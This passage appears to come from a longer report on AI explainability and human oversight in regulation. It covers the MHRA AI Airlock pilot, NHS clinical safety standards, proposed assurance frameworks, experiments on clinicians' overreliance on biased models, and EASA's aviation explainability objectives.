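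The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) notes that the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 do not cover explainability, transparency or interpretability. It adds that many devices already in use, some in high-risk settings, are not fully explainable. A guidance standard, BS/AAMI 34971, defines explainability as an AI system's ability to present the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand.

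### The explainability workshop

The Airlock's pilot ended in March 2025. It drew 40 applications, and four companies completed it. They tested their products in expert workshops, in secure computing environments and in hospitals, where staff ran the AI alongside their normal work without using its output to treat anyone. The MHRA did not review the companies' technical files or see their test data, so the product results come from the companies alone, and completing the pilot did not mean a product was approved.

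MHRA held the explainability workshop online on 18 March 2025. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* lists experts from MHRA, the NHS, industry, universities and NICE, the body that writes treatment guidelines for the NHS. It does not mention patients among the participants, so other people described what patients need. MHRA staff took notes instead of recording the session, and the agency treats the findings as exploratory.

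| Group | What participants thought it needs to know |
|---|---|
| Developers | How the system works and how to fix it when it goes wrong |
| Regulators | Whether the system is safe and works as it should, with details of how it reaches decisions |
| Clinicians | Whether a suggestion fits accepted medical practice, so that they can accept or override it |
| Patients | In plain language, how the decision about their health came about, so that they can give informed consent |

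The workshop matched regulators with global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour across all cases, and clinicians with local explanations, which cover a single case. The match for clinicians is the weakest, because a clinician can compare a suggestion with accepted practice without any explanation of the model, and an explanation can sound medically correct even when the model has learned a shortcut.

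Participants then split into groups to work on OncoFlow, one of the pilot products. Hospital cancer teams meet to agree each patient's treatment, and OncoFlow prepares the case for them. One model extracts facts from the patient's scan and tissue reports, and a second matches those facts to treatment guidelines. The groups considered three ways of explaining the result:

- An explainability statement describes in ordinary language how the product works. Participants found that existing statements say too little about how users will interpret and act on the information.
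- Model reasoning sets out the steps from the patient's reports to the recommendation. Participants thought it would take time to read at first and less as teams got used to it. They wanted it to show which sources were missing, since a patient's preferences and social circumstances may not be in the record at all.
- Quantitative methods score the inputs. Participants discussed SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around one case. They worried that the factors with the highest scores might not match clinical reasoning, and that users would need an explanation of the scoring method too.

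Participants disagreed about how much explanation users need. Academic experts said some users are content with a system that performs well, while others won't use one without reasons. One participant thought the need for explanation depended more on what the system is used for than on whether a person checks its output. Another stressed how much users know about AI. Some argued that knowing a little is dangerous because it makes users overconfident. Participants saw the appeal of using a second AI to check the first, but some asked what a clinician should do if the two disagreed or were both wrong.

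Participants also saw value in comparing several explanation methods and checking the results against clinicians' expectations. Neither check would establish that the explanations are faithful.

The workshop suggested that MHRA set separate criteria for each user group and endorse a standard template for explainability statements. It also favoured screens that show a summary first and more detail on request. The pilot's formal recommendations, which are more general, are that MHRA issue guidance telling developers to tailor explanations to the clinical question, the risk and the time available, train users better, and, where appropriate, show what a model left out as well as what it used.

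### What the product tests measured

OncoFlow's developers tested it on 9,000 tissue reports and 3,000 scan reports from breast cancer patients at Barts Health NHS Trust in London. Large language models did much better than hand-written extraction rules, which anyone can read, and the best model reached about 90% accuracy. This is some evidence of a trade-off between readability and performance, although earlier MHRA work had described the idea that interpretability must reduce accuracy as a myth. The result does not contradict Rudin's argument, because that argument concerns structured data with meaningful features and these reports are free text.

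According to SHAP, the most influential features were the cancer's spread to distant organs and the patient's HER2 status, a marker that guides drug choice. An overall ranking like this cannot show whether the model took a particular patient's tumour size from the right sentence. Clinicians reviewed the outputs, but the MHRA reports no test of whether the SHAP scores faithfully reflected the model's behaviour.

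The developers also surveyed 16 clinicians. Twelve rated understanding the AI's reasoning as extremely important. Seven wanted a full breakdown of data and logic, six wanted step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a brief summary. Fifteen valued knowing how the model weighted clinical features. MHRA takes this as validating the relevance of tools like SHAP and LIME, but the survey does not show that these tools supply correct weights. It also did not measure whether any explanation helped clinicians catch a wrong recommendation.

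OncoFlow's most useful explanation may be its simplest, the guideline passages that its treatment model retrieves and bases its suggestion on. A clinician can open the guideline and check whether the passage exists, is current and supports the suggestion. The best version retrieved the relevant European and NICE guidelines 92% of the time. However, a correct citation does not show that the model found the most relevant passage, and MHRA reports that the model could miss key recommendations in badly structured documents.

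SmartGuideline, which answers doctors' questions from NICE guidelines, also retrieves its sources. It invented no information in its answers to 436 test questions, while ChatGPT-4o invented information in 23. At 95% confidence, SmartGuideline's true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. In a separate session with 19 trainee family doctors, 83% found the answers moderately or strongly explainable. The developers could not establish how much explainability would be enough, and thought the amount needed would vary with the doctor's knowledge.

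Explanations protect patients only if someone pays attention to them. FAMOS, a monitoring dashboard, tracked how often staff at two hospitals agreed with AI readings of chest X-rays. Agreement rose over time in Glasgow and stayed fairly stable in Leeds. The Glasgow readers were all trainees, sometimes working at night, while three of the four Leeds readers had over ten years' experience and all four worked daytime hours. The MHRA suspects automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it. But the analysis was interim, and a single reader could account for much of the trend. Rising agreement is also harmless if the AI is right. A better measure would be how often staff accept AI readings known to be wrong.

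The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products. One of them, PANProfiler Colorectal, analyses digital slides of tissue for signs of cancer. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), it explains its results with measurements of the tissue and tumour in the sample. MHRA considers this easier to verify than a heatmap. A pathologist can measure the same slide and compare the figures, but an accurate measurement of the tumour does not prove that the diagnosis depended on it.

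TORTUS, which drafts clinical notes, had a precision of 0.989 in real use, so roughly one item in 90 was wrong. Workshop participants in this phase expected users to check such a reliable product less carefully over time. The MHRA suggests that the time users spend reviewing notes and the amount they edit could indirectly show whether they are still checking.

### Advice so far, and few rules

Little of this has become binding. The second phase ended with 31 recommendations, and the only one that mentions explainability is that makers of AI diagnostics should design explanations in close collaboration with clinical users. The standard template for explainability statements is not among them. The programme came closest to legislation on device updates. While MHRA was writing the report, a draft law appeared with provisions for predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer agrees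 in advance which changes it may make to a device. Such a plan could usefully list the explanations the manufacturer has to produce again after each change.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which drew on the Airlock's findings, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. They are advisory, and the government is to respond separately. The Commission consulted patients. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes the Commission's deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, as saying that patients want to know when AI is used, that it supports clinicians instead of replacing them, and that someone is clearly accountable. None of these requires an explanation of how the model works.

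According to MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026), the Airlock continues with funding of £1.2 million a year until 2029, and clear guidance is one of the aims.

### Hazard logs and clinical safety cases

The NHS has its own safety process for health software, separate from device approval. It uses two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the hospitals and other care organisations that use the software. Under both, an organisation keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could contribute to harm, the controls for each and the evidence that they work. It also writes a clinical safety case, in which it argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, reviews the risks and signs off the system.

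The manufacturer and the hospital need separate logs because the two organisations can see different hazards. For a hypothetical system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the manufacturer might log that the model misses patients with a normal white blood cell count. The hospital might log that warnings appear on a screen nobody watches at night, a hazard that no explanation of the model would reveal.

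The current versions of the clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies must by law "have regard to" them, which is a weaker duty than having to comply. Recent changes in the law allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers. All 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 identified gaps in the standards, including the governance of AI. NHS England then consulted on whether the implementation guidance should extend to AI and whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all.

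That consultation closed on 11 September 2026, and a report on the responses is to follow. NHS England's catalogue entry for DCB0129, *Clinical risk management* (2018), lists the standard as active, and NHS England also lists DCB0160 as active. For now, a safety officer who wants to use a SHAP chart as evidence has to decide without specific guidance what it proves.

### Five checkpoints and a simulated sepsis model

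*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* proposes the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework (ECSF) to fill this gap. Robert Gigiu, an independent researcher, developed the framework alone. He describes it as conceptual and has not tested it in the NHS. The ECSF adds explanations to existing documents at five checkpoints, without requiring new documents.

| Checkpoint | Explanations to include | Where they go |
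|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard identification | Feature rankings for the whole model, checks for bias | Hazard log |
| 2. Validation | SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals for individual cases | Clinical risk management file |
| 3. Clinical evaluation | Heatmaps or written reasons that clinicians have tried out | Clinical evaluation report |
| 4. Risk control | A summary linking the explanations to the safety argument | Clinical safety case |
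| 5. Monitoring | Changes in explanations over time | Monitoring plan and reports |

Gigiu illustrates the scheme with a simulated model that predicts sepsis from vital signs and blood tests. A SHAP analysis shows that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count, and too little to breathing rate and lactate, which often builds up in the blood during sepsis. Gigiu records a new hazard, that the model may miss patients with unusual symptoms, along with how this could happen and what harm it could do.

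The developers then add data and retrain the model. New SHAP results look more balanced, and LIME explanations of individual predictions fit what doctors know about the body. Both sets of results go into the clinical safety case, although the framework's table assigns validation evidence to the risk management file. Clinicians review contrasting examples on a dashboard. After release, regular audits check for shifts in feature importance. The example leaves out the fourth checkpoint, where someone would have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

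The links from hazard to monitoring are easy to follow. The hazard is a missed case of sepsis, but the example doesn't include the number of patients the model missed. The evidence that the developers have controlled the hazard is a chart that looks better than before. The right weight for lactate is also unclear. Doctors often order the test only when they already suspect sepsis, so a model that relied heavily on it might be detecting their suspicion, much as the ventilator model may have detected that weaning had begun. Retraining alone can also change the ranking of correlated inputs.

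A direct test would use patients who were not in the training data. It would count missed cases among those with normal white cell counts before and after retraining, as well as the extra false alarms. The SHAP chart would still have been useful because it suggested which patients to check.

The monitoring step needs similar care. Feature importance may shift because a hospital starts admitting older patients, even though predictions stay as accurate, and it can also stay the same while accuracy falls. A shift is a reason to check the error rates.

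Gigiu's most practical suggestion is to store every chart with a digital fingerprint of the model or data that produced it. An assessor could then see at once whether a chart in the safety case came from a model the hospital no longer uses.

### Ward and Habli's argument for a particular audience

The ECSF specifies where an explanation goes, but the safety officer also has to decide whether it is good enough for the people who will use it. Ward and Habli break that judgement into parts that an assessor can challenge separately. Their top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and the developer has to fill in which model, what kind of interpretability and which context. Three claims support it:

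1. The method is right. It gives the kind of explanation that the top claim requires, and it is faithful enough to what the model does.
2. The context is right. The explanation reaches the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting. A diagnostic tool may need to explain every result to the doctor, whereas a self-driving car may need to explain itself only after an incident.
3. The format is right, so that this audience can understand it.

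Separating the claims matters because success on one cannot make up for failure on another. OncoFlow's survey records what clinicians like to read, so it is evidence about format but does not support the claim of faithfulness, which the ventilator safety case later left out.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a system that DeepMind built to detect eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and how urgently to refer the patient. Eye specialists reason in the same order, so they can inspect the map alongside each diagnosis. Ward and Habli regard the map as a faithful explanation by definition, because it is part of the system rather than an account produced afterwards.

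They are right about the overall sequence, because the diagnosis can only come from the map. A doctor who spots a mistake in the map has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But how each network produces its output remains unexplained. The second network could produce a wrong diagnosis from a correct map, and the doctor would see only the map and the diagnosis. An assessor could investigate by editing the map and checking whether the diagnosis changes as a specialist would expect.

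Ward and Habli leave the question of whether developers can use the pattern to future work. The pattern also has no threshold for "sufficiently", so two assessors could fill it in identically and reach different verdicts.

### One record and several explanations

A single explanation is unlikely to satisfy all three claims for everyone. Developers need enough detail to reproduce an error, which would overwhelm a cancer team with a few minutes per patient, and a summary short enough for the team would leave out what developers need to find the error. Gigiu proposes three tiers, with simple outputs for clinicians, audit trails for safety officers and technical diagnostics for developers, but does not include a tier for patients.

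The tiers could still use the same record. The MHRA mentions that OncoFlow can struggle when a scan report suggests a cancer has spread but the tissue report does not confirm it. Suppose a similar system assumes the cancer has spread and recommends drugs instead of surgery.

| Who | What they might challenge | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | "Nobody told me it had spread" | That AI was used, the facts it assumed, who made the decision and how to ask for a review |
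| Clinician | Whether the recommendation rests on a confirmed fact | The sentence from each report, any conflict between them, the guideline passage and its date |
| Assessor | Whether this happens often enough to undermine the safety case | The hazard log entry, the error rate when reports conflict, and how often clinicians overrule the system |
| Developer | Which component failed | The exact inputs, model version, instructions to the model, retrieved passages and intermediate outputs |

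If the software allows it, the clinician can also change "spread" to "unconfirmed", rerun the treatment model and see whether the recommendation changes. This tests the system itself on that patient's case and requires no knowledge of SHAP. The patient could also learn that the choice between drugs and surgery depends on one unconfirmed finding, and ask for another test.

OncoFlow already logged its recommendations, users' interactions and the source documents, each with a unique identifier. These records cover much of the table. The versions for different readers should come directly from such a log. If a language model wrote the patient's summary separately, it could give a reason missing from the clinician's version, and neither reader would notice.

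Some challenges to an AI recommendation concern information the system never had. A patient may refuse a drug because its side effects would prevent them from caring for a child, and even a perfect account of the model's reasoning would not include this reason. Workshop participants suggested a patient diary that the cancer team could read alongside the AI's output. A person could also add a line to the record about what the patient said and how the team took it into account.

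## A randomised study of clinicians: whether explanations help people catch a wrong model

The Airlock's monitoring dashboard recorded how often hospital staff agreed with an AI, but not how often they accepted its mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring the latter by giving clinicians advice from a deliberately faulty model. They also tested explanations, a remedy that regulators favour. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review its reasoning before acting on its advice.

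### Nine patients and a model that looked at bones

The experiment ran from April 2022 to January 2023 in 13 US states, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each received nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The cases included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

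The first two vignettes came without AI and gave a baseline. The next six included AI ratings, from a sound model in three vignettes and a biased model in the other three. The ninth came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The team randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the ratings alone and 226 to see them with a heatmap over the X-ray.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the planted biases, in which the model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these heatmaps obviously wrong and expected clinicians to notice.

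| Condition | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Sound model, ratings only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Sound model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, ratings only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat or done slight harm. They are very unlikely to have recovered all of the 11.3 points lost, because even the top of the interval is well below that. Without heatmaps, most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

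These clinicians mostly did not treat the heatmaps as a warning, even though they saw roughly the kind that should expose a defective model. Such a heatmap is faithful to the model and looks wrong, as in the earlier example of the stop-sign detector that reacted to poles. A faithful explanation is therefore not enough if the person looking at it doesn't know what a bad one means.

### Oversight as a safety measure

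An engineer who cites human oversight in a safety case is claiming that people will stop some of the model's errors. The experiment provides very little support for this claim when the people are hospital clinicians and the explanations are heatmaps.

Average accuracy can also make the arrangement look safer than it is. When clinicians saw heatmaps, their accuracy rose 4.4 points with the sound model and fell 9.1 points with the biased one. At those rates, a hospital's average accuracy would still rise if its model was biased for fewer than about a third of patients. But if the bias concerned age, patients over 80 would bear most of the loss, and their care could get worse while the hospital's average improved.

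The result measures how much bad advice harmed the clinicians' judgement. Counting the errors they stopped would require a comparison with the biased model working alone, so the result does not show that oversight is worthless.

The study also tested only one format of explanation, in a web survey. Clinicians might be more careful with real patients, but on a ward they would also face interruptions and deadlines. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial by Rohan Khera and colleagues, who expected time pressure to make such errors worse. It also reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. A clinician who has never heard of shortcuts has little reason to worry about a highlighted collarbone, so training might change the result. According to Healthcare Dive, the team suggested more experience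 with explanations and thought text might work better than images.

### The false-hope argument

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) had already argued that current explanation methods are unlikely to create justified trust, show how a decision came about or reduce bias when a clinician is deciding about one patient. Users often cannot tell whether an explanation of a single case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing on data from inside and outside the developer's institution, and warn against making explainability a condition of clinical use.

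The planted age bias fits their argument well, because a table of error rates by age group would probably have exposed it before any clinician had to interpret a heatmap.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that the objection mostly concerns images, where a highlighted region does not show what the model recognised in it. Health records are different because each input has a clear meaning. A doctor who learns that a prediction relied on body mass index and glucose can consider whether that makes sense.

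This is right about the inputs but less convincing about the scores. The ventilator network's top features all had clear meanings, but clinicians still could not tell whether the network had detected a patient's recovery or a colleague's preparations for extubation.

Cinà and colleagues also see no need to choose between testing and explaining. They regard thorough testing as the default and think explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before they pay for a clinical trial. That seems correct, but it mainly supports explanations for developers, while Ghassemi and colleagues object to their use at the bedside. Cinà and colleagues recommend training for bedside users who misread explanations. They point out that researchers often misuse p-values too, and do not consider that a good reason to abandon significance testing.

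*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's computation, just as doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement. It cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 points more accurate with saliency maps than with an unexplained AI. The radiologists were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. Jabbour's team hoped to find this effect, so the dispute is largely about which result is typical.

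### How overall accuracy hides overreliance

Overreliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong. Experiments that report only overall accuracy can miss it, because overall accuracy combines two quantities:

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

Here $q$ is the share of cases in which the advice is right, $a$ is the person's accuracy on those cases and $b$ is their accuracy on the others. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, and an explanation makes its advice more persuasive, raising $a$ from 90% to 94% and lowering $b$ from 60% to 40%. Overall accuracy rises from 88.5% to 91.3%, but people now go wrong in 60% of the cases with bad advice, up from 40%. A safety case that relies on people to catch errors therefore needs evidence about $b$.

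Some experiments cannot show whether explanations help people catch a wrong model. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the participants received only correct advice.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested both right and wrong advice. They randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and asked each radiologist to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group had no AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have long overtaken, in one of three formats. The table shows how often these radiologists agreed with GPT-4's diagnosis, with ranges that depend on whether its explanation was correct.

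| What GPT-4 supplied | Agreement when its diagnosis was right | Agreement when its diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. This is true when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong answers about as often as those who saw the plain diagnosis, and their higher accuracy came mostly from something other than rejecting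 those answers.

Part of the effect came from greater agreement with right answers, and part came from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. When the team kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect, although this also removed many cases where advice could make a difference. The 30% figure for wrong diagnoses is based on four cases, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement or decline.

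The largest synthesis has a similar limitation. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI in many fields. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways, and a gain over people alone can come entirely from following a good model more closely.

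### Tests that included wrong advice

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations in medical imaging. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and improved diagnosis or other decisions in 23 of 34. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, one had mixed results, one found no effect and two found harm.

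About two thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias. The largest had 118 participants, so the review evidently leaves out Jabbour's much larger experiment. Several of the better studies found little benefit from heatmaps:

- Thirty-five neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and saliency maps. The last increase was not significant, and 31% of the decisions they changed after seeing an explanation were changes for the worse.
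- Twenty-eight clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.
- Forty-five emergency physicians used an accurate model with heatmaps on real patients, and did not change their diagnoses.

Both positive safety results came from designs that make clinicians compare alternatives. In one, 10 clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues think that comparison makes people deliberate instead of just viewing a highlighted region. However, Spitzer's ranked list also offered alternatives, and radiologists who saw it followed wrong advice the most. The list may have encouraged less doubt than evidence against a diagnosis would, because a list of five can look complete.

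### Expertise, time and the cost of checking

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which used heatmaps, wrong advice reduced accuracy by 4.8% overall and 9.6% among students. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, the effect also weakened with clinical experience. According to *MDEF-AI*, however, expertise does not reliably protect people in routine tasks. Hospitals are most likely to use AI all day for those tasks.

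*MDEF-AI* also lists time pressure among the main causes of automation bias, along with high system accuracy and eye-catching displays. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports overreliance in some studies where clinicians were short of time or found the explanations highly reassuring. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making users wait thirty seconds or record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Either measure might work, but in a busy department it would add time to every case, including the great majority in which the model is right.

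People defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This may explain why saliency maps helped Senoner's radiologists and not Jabbour's clinicians. A map that marks a suspected lung lesion shows a radiologist where to look, and the radiologist may then be able to confirm or rule out the lesion from the X-ray itself. A map that highlights the collarbones suggests that something is wrong with the model, but the clinician still has to work out why the patient can't breathe. Neither experiment varied the ease of checking on its own, so this explanation remains a guess. Ud Din and colleagues also mention evidence against it, an experiment with 92 radiologists in which heatmaps did not reduce overreliance on incorrect suggestions.

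Explanations may matter less than other factors. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* compares four commonly studied influences on clinicians. Whether the AI was correct and the clinician's prior attitude towards it had more consistent effects than explanations or expertise.

### How to test professional assessors

These clinical experiments tested people who diagnose patients, so the results may not carry over to professional assessors who review safety cases. An assessor judges a model instead of a single case, has days instead of minutes, can ask for more tests and expects to find faults. But an assessor may have no medical training and might not realise that a highlighted collarbone is irrelevant to pneumonia.

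A useful test would give assessors realistic safety cases, some for models with planted faults and some for sound models, without saying how many there were of each. The faults should include kinds that the explanations do not reveal. The organisers would randomly assign assessors to one of three groups:

- The first receives the ordinary safety case.
- The second also receives explanations.
- The third receives extra test results instead, such as error rates by age group, that take about as long to read.

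The third group matters because explanations take up an assessor's time, and Ghassemi and colleagues would expect more testing to be a better use of that time.

The main outcomes should be the share of defective models that assessors reject and the share of sound ones they accept. If explanations raised the rejection of defective models from 50% to 70%, but also raised the rejection of sound models from 30% to 50%, they would have made assessors stricter but not clearly better at telling the two apart. Assessors should also have to name the fault, since they could reject a defective model for an irrelevant reason. Asking them whether they understood the explanation is a poor substitute for these measures. One study in Ud Din's review found that ophthalmologists often overestimated their own comprehension.

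The number of verdicts needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the detection rates in the two groups under comparison. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If explanations raised detection from 40% to 60%, the test would need about 95 independent verdicts on defective models in each group. With five defective models per assessor, that means at least 19 assessors in each group and 57 in all, and somewhat more in practice because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. If each assessor also reviewed five sound models and spent a day on every safety case, the test would take each of them two working weeks.

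## Aviation rules and certification experts: what counts as acceptable evidence

Aviation assessors check a developer's evidence against objectives set by a regulator, which in Europe is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, contains 19 objectives on explainability. EASA presents the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance, and warns that current technology may not meet some of them. Developers can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist.

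### Explanations for two audiences

According to EASA, four groups need explanations: those who develop an AI system, certify it, use it in operation, or analyse afterwards what it did. Engineers, certifiers and investigators want a detailed view of the model's inner workings, while flight crew and air traffic controllers want information that suits their current task. EASA therefore sets separate objectives for development and later analysis (EXP-01 to EXP-09) and for operation (EXP-10 to EXP-19).

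| Objective | What the developer should do | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01, 02 | List who needs explanations, apart from the end users, and what for | Engineers, certifiers, investigators |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document explanation methods that meet those needs | The same |
| EXP-04 | Give a level of confidence with the output | The same |
| EXP-05 to 08 | Monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits, and record the results | The same |
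| EXP-09 | Record enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards | The same |
| EXP-10 | Decide what explanation each output needs | Crew, controllers |
| EXP-11, 12 | Make explanations clear, and relevant enough for the user to judge the decision | The same |
| EXP-13, 14 | Set the level of detail, and let users adjust it where the system allows | The same |
| EXP-15, 16 | Decide when explanations appear, and provide more on request | The same |
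| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | The same |
| EXP-18, 19 | Train users to handle the monitors' warnings, and tell them about unsafe conditions in time | The same |

Of the first nine objectives, only EXP-03 calls for the developer to name explanation methods. EASA's examples, mainly for image networks, include saliency maps and pictures of what individual filters respond to. Six of the nine objectives cover confidence signals, monitoring and recording, and are similar to SAFEXPLAIN's runtime checks. An assessor can test most of these six without trusting any explanation, for instance by feeding in data from outside the approved conditions and counting how often the monitor detects it.

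Under EXP-02, EASA expects explanations to help strengthen the link between input and output, detect bias that remains after training, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviours. Explanation methods are poorly suited to supporting that last claim because, as the experiments with planted faults showed, a clean result is weak evidence of a sound model. EASA therefore also relies on "learning assurance", which it treats as a prerequisite for explainability. Learning assurance is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well on new data.

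The objectives for crew and controllers depend on how much authority the AI has. At Level 1A, it only improves what people perceive, and existing cockpit design rules are enough. At Level 1B, it helps them choose, for example by suggesting a diversion route, and they need to know enough to accept or reject the suggestion. At Level 2, it also acts, under their oversight.

The first approvals may therefore provide little experience with explanations for pilots. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names runway overrun alerts and then traffic detection as the likely first applications. EASA's example of Level 1A is a cockpit display that helps the crew see other traffic. If a traffic detector is classified as Level 1A, its developer still has to satisfy engineers, certifiers and investigators, but will not need a new kind of explanation for the crew.

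### An AI system that lowers the undercarriage

Under EXP-15, the developer should decide when an explanation will be available, considering how urgent the situation is, what the user needs and how the timing affects the operation. EASA gives the example of a system that can lower an aircraft's undercarriage. The crew should get the information before the wheels come down, because lowering them changes how the aircraft performs. Advance notice also avoids startling the pilots and gives them time to react.

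If the system displays "Gear down in 10 seconds: 8 miles from runway", an assessor could put crews in a simulator, measure the delay and count how many cancel the action when it is wrong, such as when the aircraft is still flying too fast to lower the wheels safely. The requirement is measurable, but EXP-15 sets no minimum, so the developer has to supply the numbers.

Timing the explanation is harder if the aircraft is already low and its wheels are still up. EASA wants crews to be told about short-term, tactical actions beforehand, but sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when time is critical. Lowering the wheels at the last moment is both tactical and urgent, so both positions apply. The developer could satisfy both by having the system first display "gear down", which the crew can read quickly, and give the reason after landing if the crew asks.

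The developer must also decide how much to explain. Under EXP-13, this depends partly on how much the crew trust the system, since EASA expects trusting users to accept less detail. Even if they do, that is a poor guide to how much they need, because pilots who trust the system too much are the least likely to question a wrong action, and a shorter message gives them even less reason to do so.

EXP-17 then covers whether the explanation is valid. Suppose the network learned from recorded flights in which crews nearly always set the flaps for landing just before they lowered the wheels. It may have learned to respond to the flaps, although the message gives distance as the reason. The message would then be clear, relevant and on time, but false. If a crew set the flaps early for some other reason, the wheels would come down early too, contrary to what the message had led the crew to expect.

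The tests for timing and clarity would not detect this. A tester would have to change the flap setting while keeping the distance fixed, then do the reverse, and see which change makes the system act. EASA suggests ways to satisfy EXP-11 to EXP-16, but for EXP-17 it gives only a one-sentence objective.

If the wheels came down at the wrong moment, investigators would rely on the data recorded under EXP-09. EASA wants recording to start automatically and to capture enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, as well as the system's interactions with the crew. On an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash and keep its data for long periods without power. The developer also has to supply tools to convert the data into a readable form, which would make investigators less dependent on the manufacturer than they were in Tempe, where Uber supplied a summary and playback of its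 own data. But the suggested contents do not mention intermediate outputs, such as the labels and predicted paths that showed where the Uber system went wrong. To find out whether a network was responding to the flaps, investigators would probably have to replay the recorded inputs with one of them changed.

### The 2025 proposal and the position in 2026

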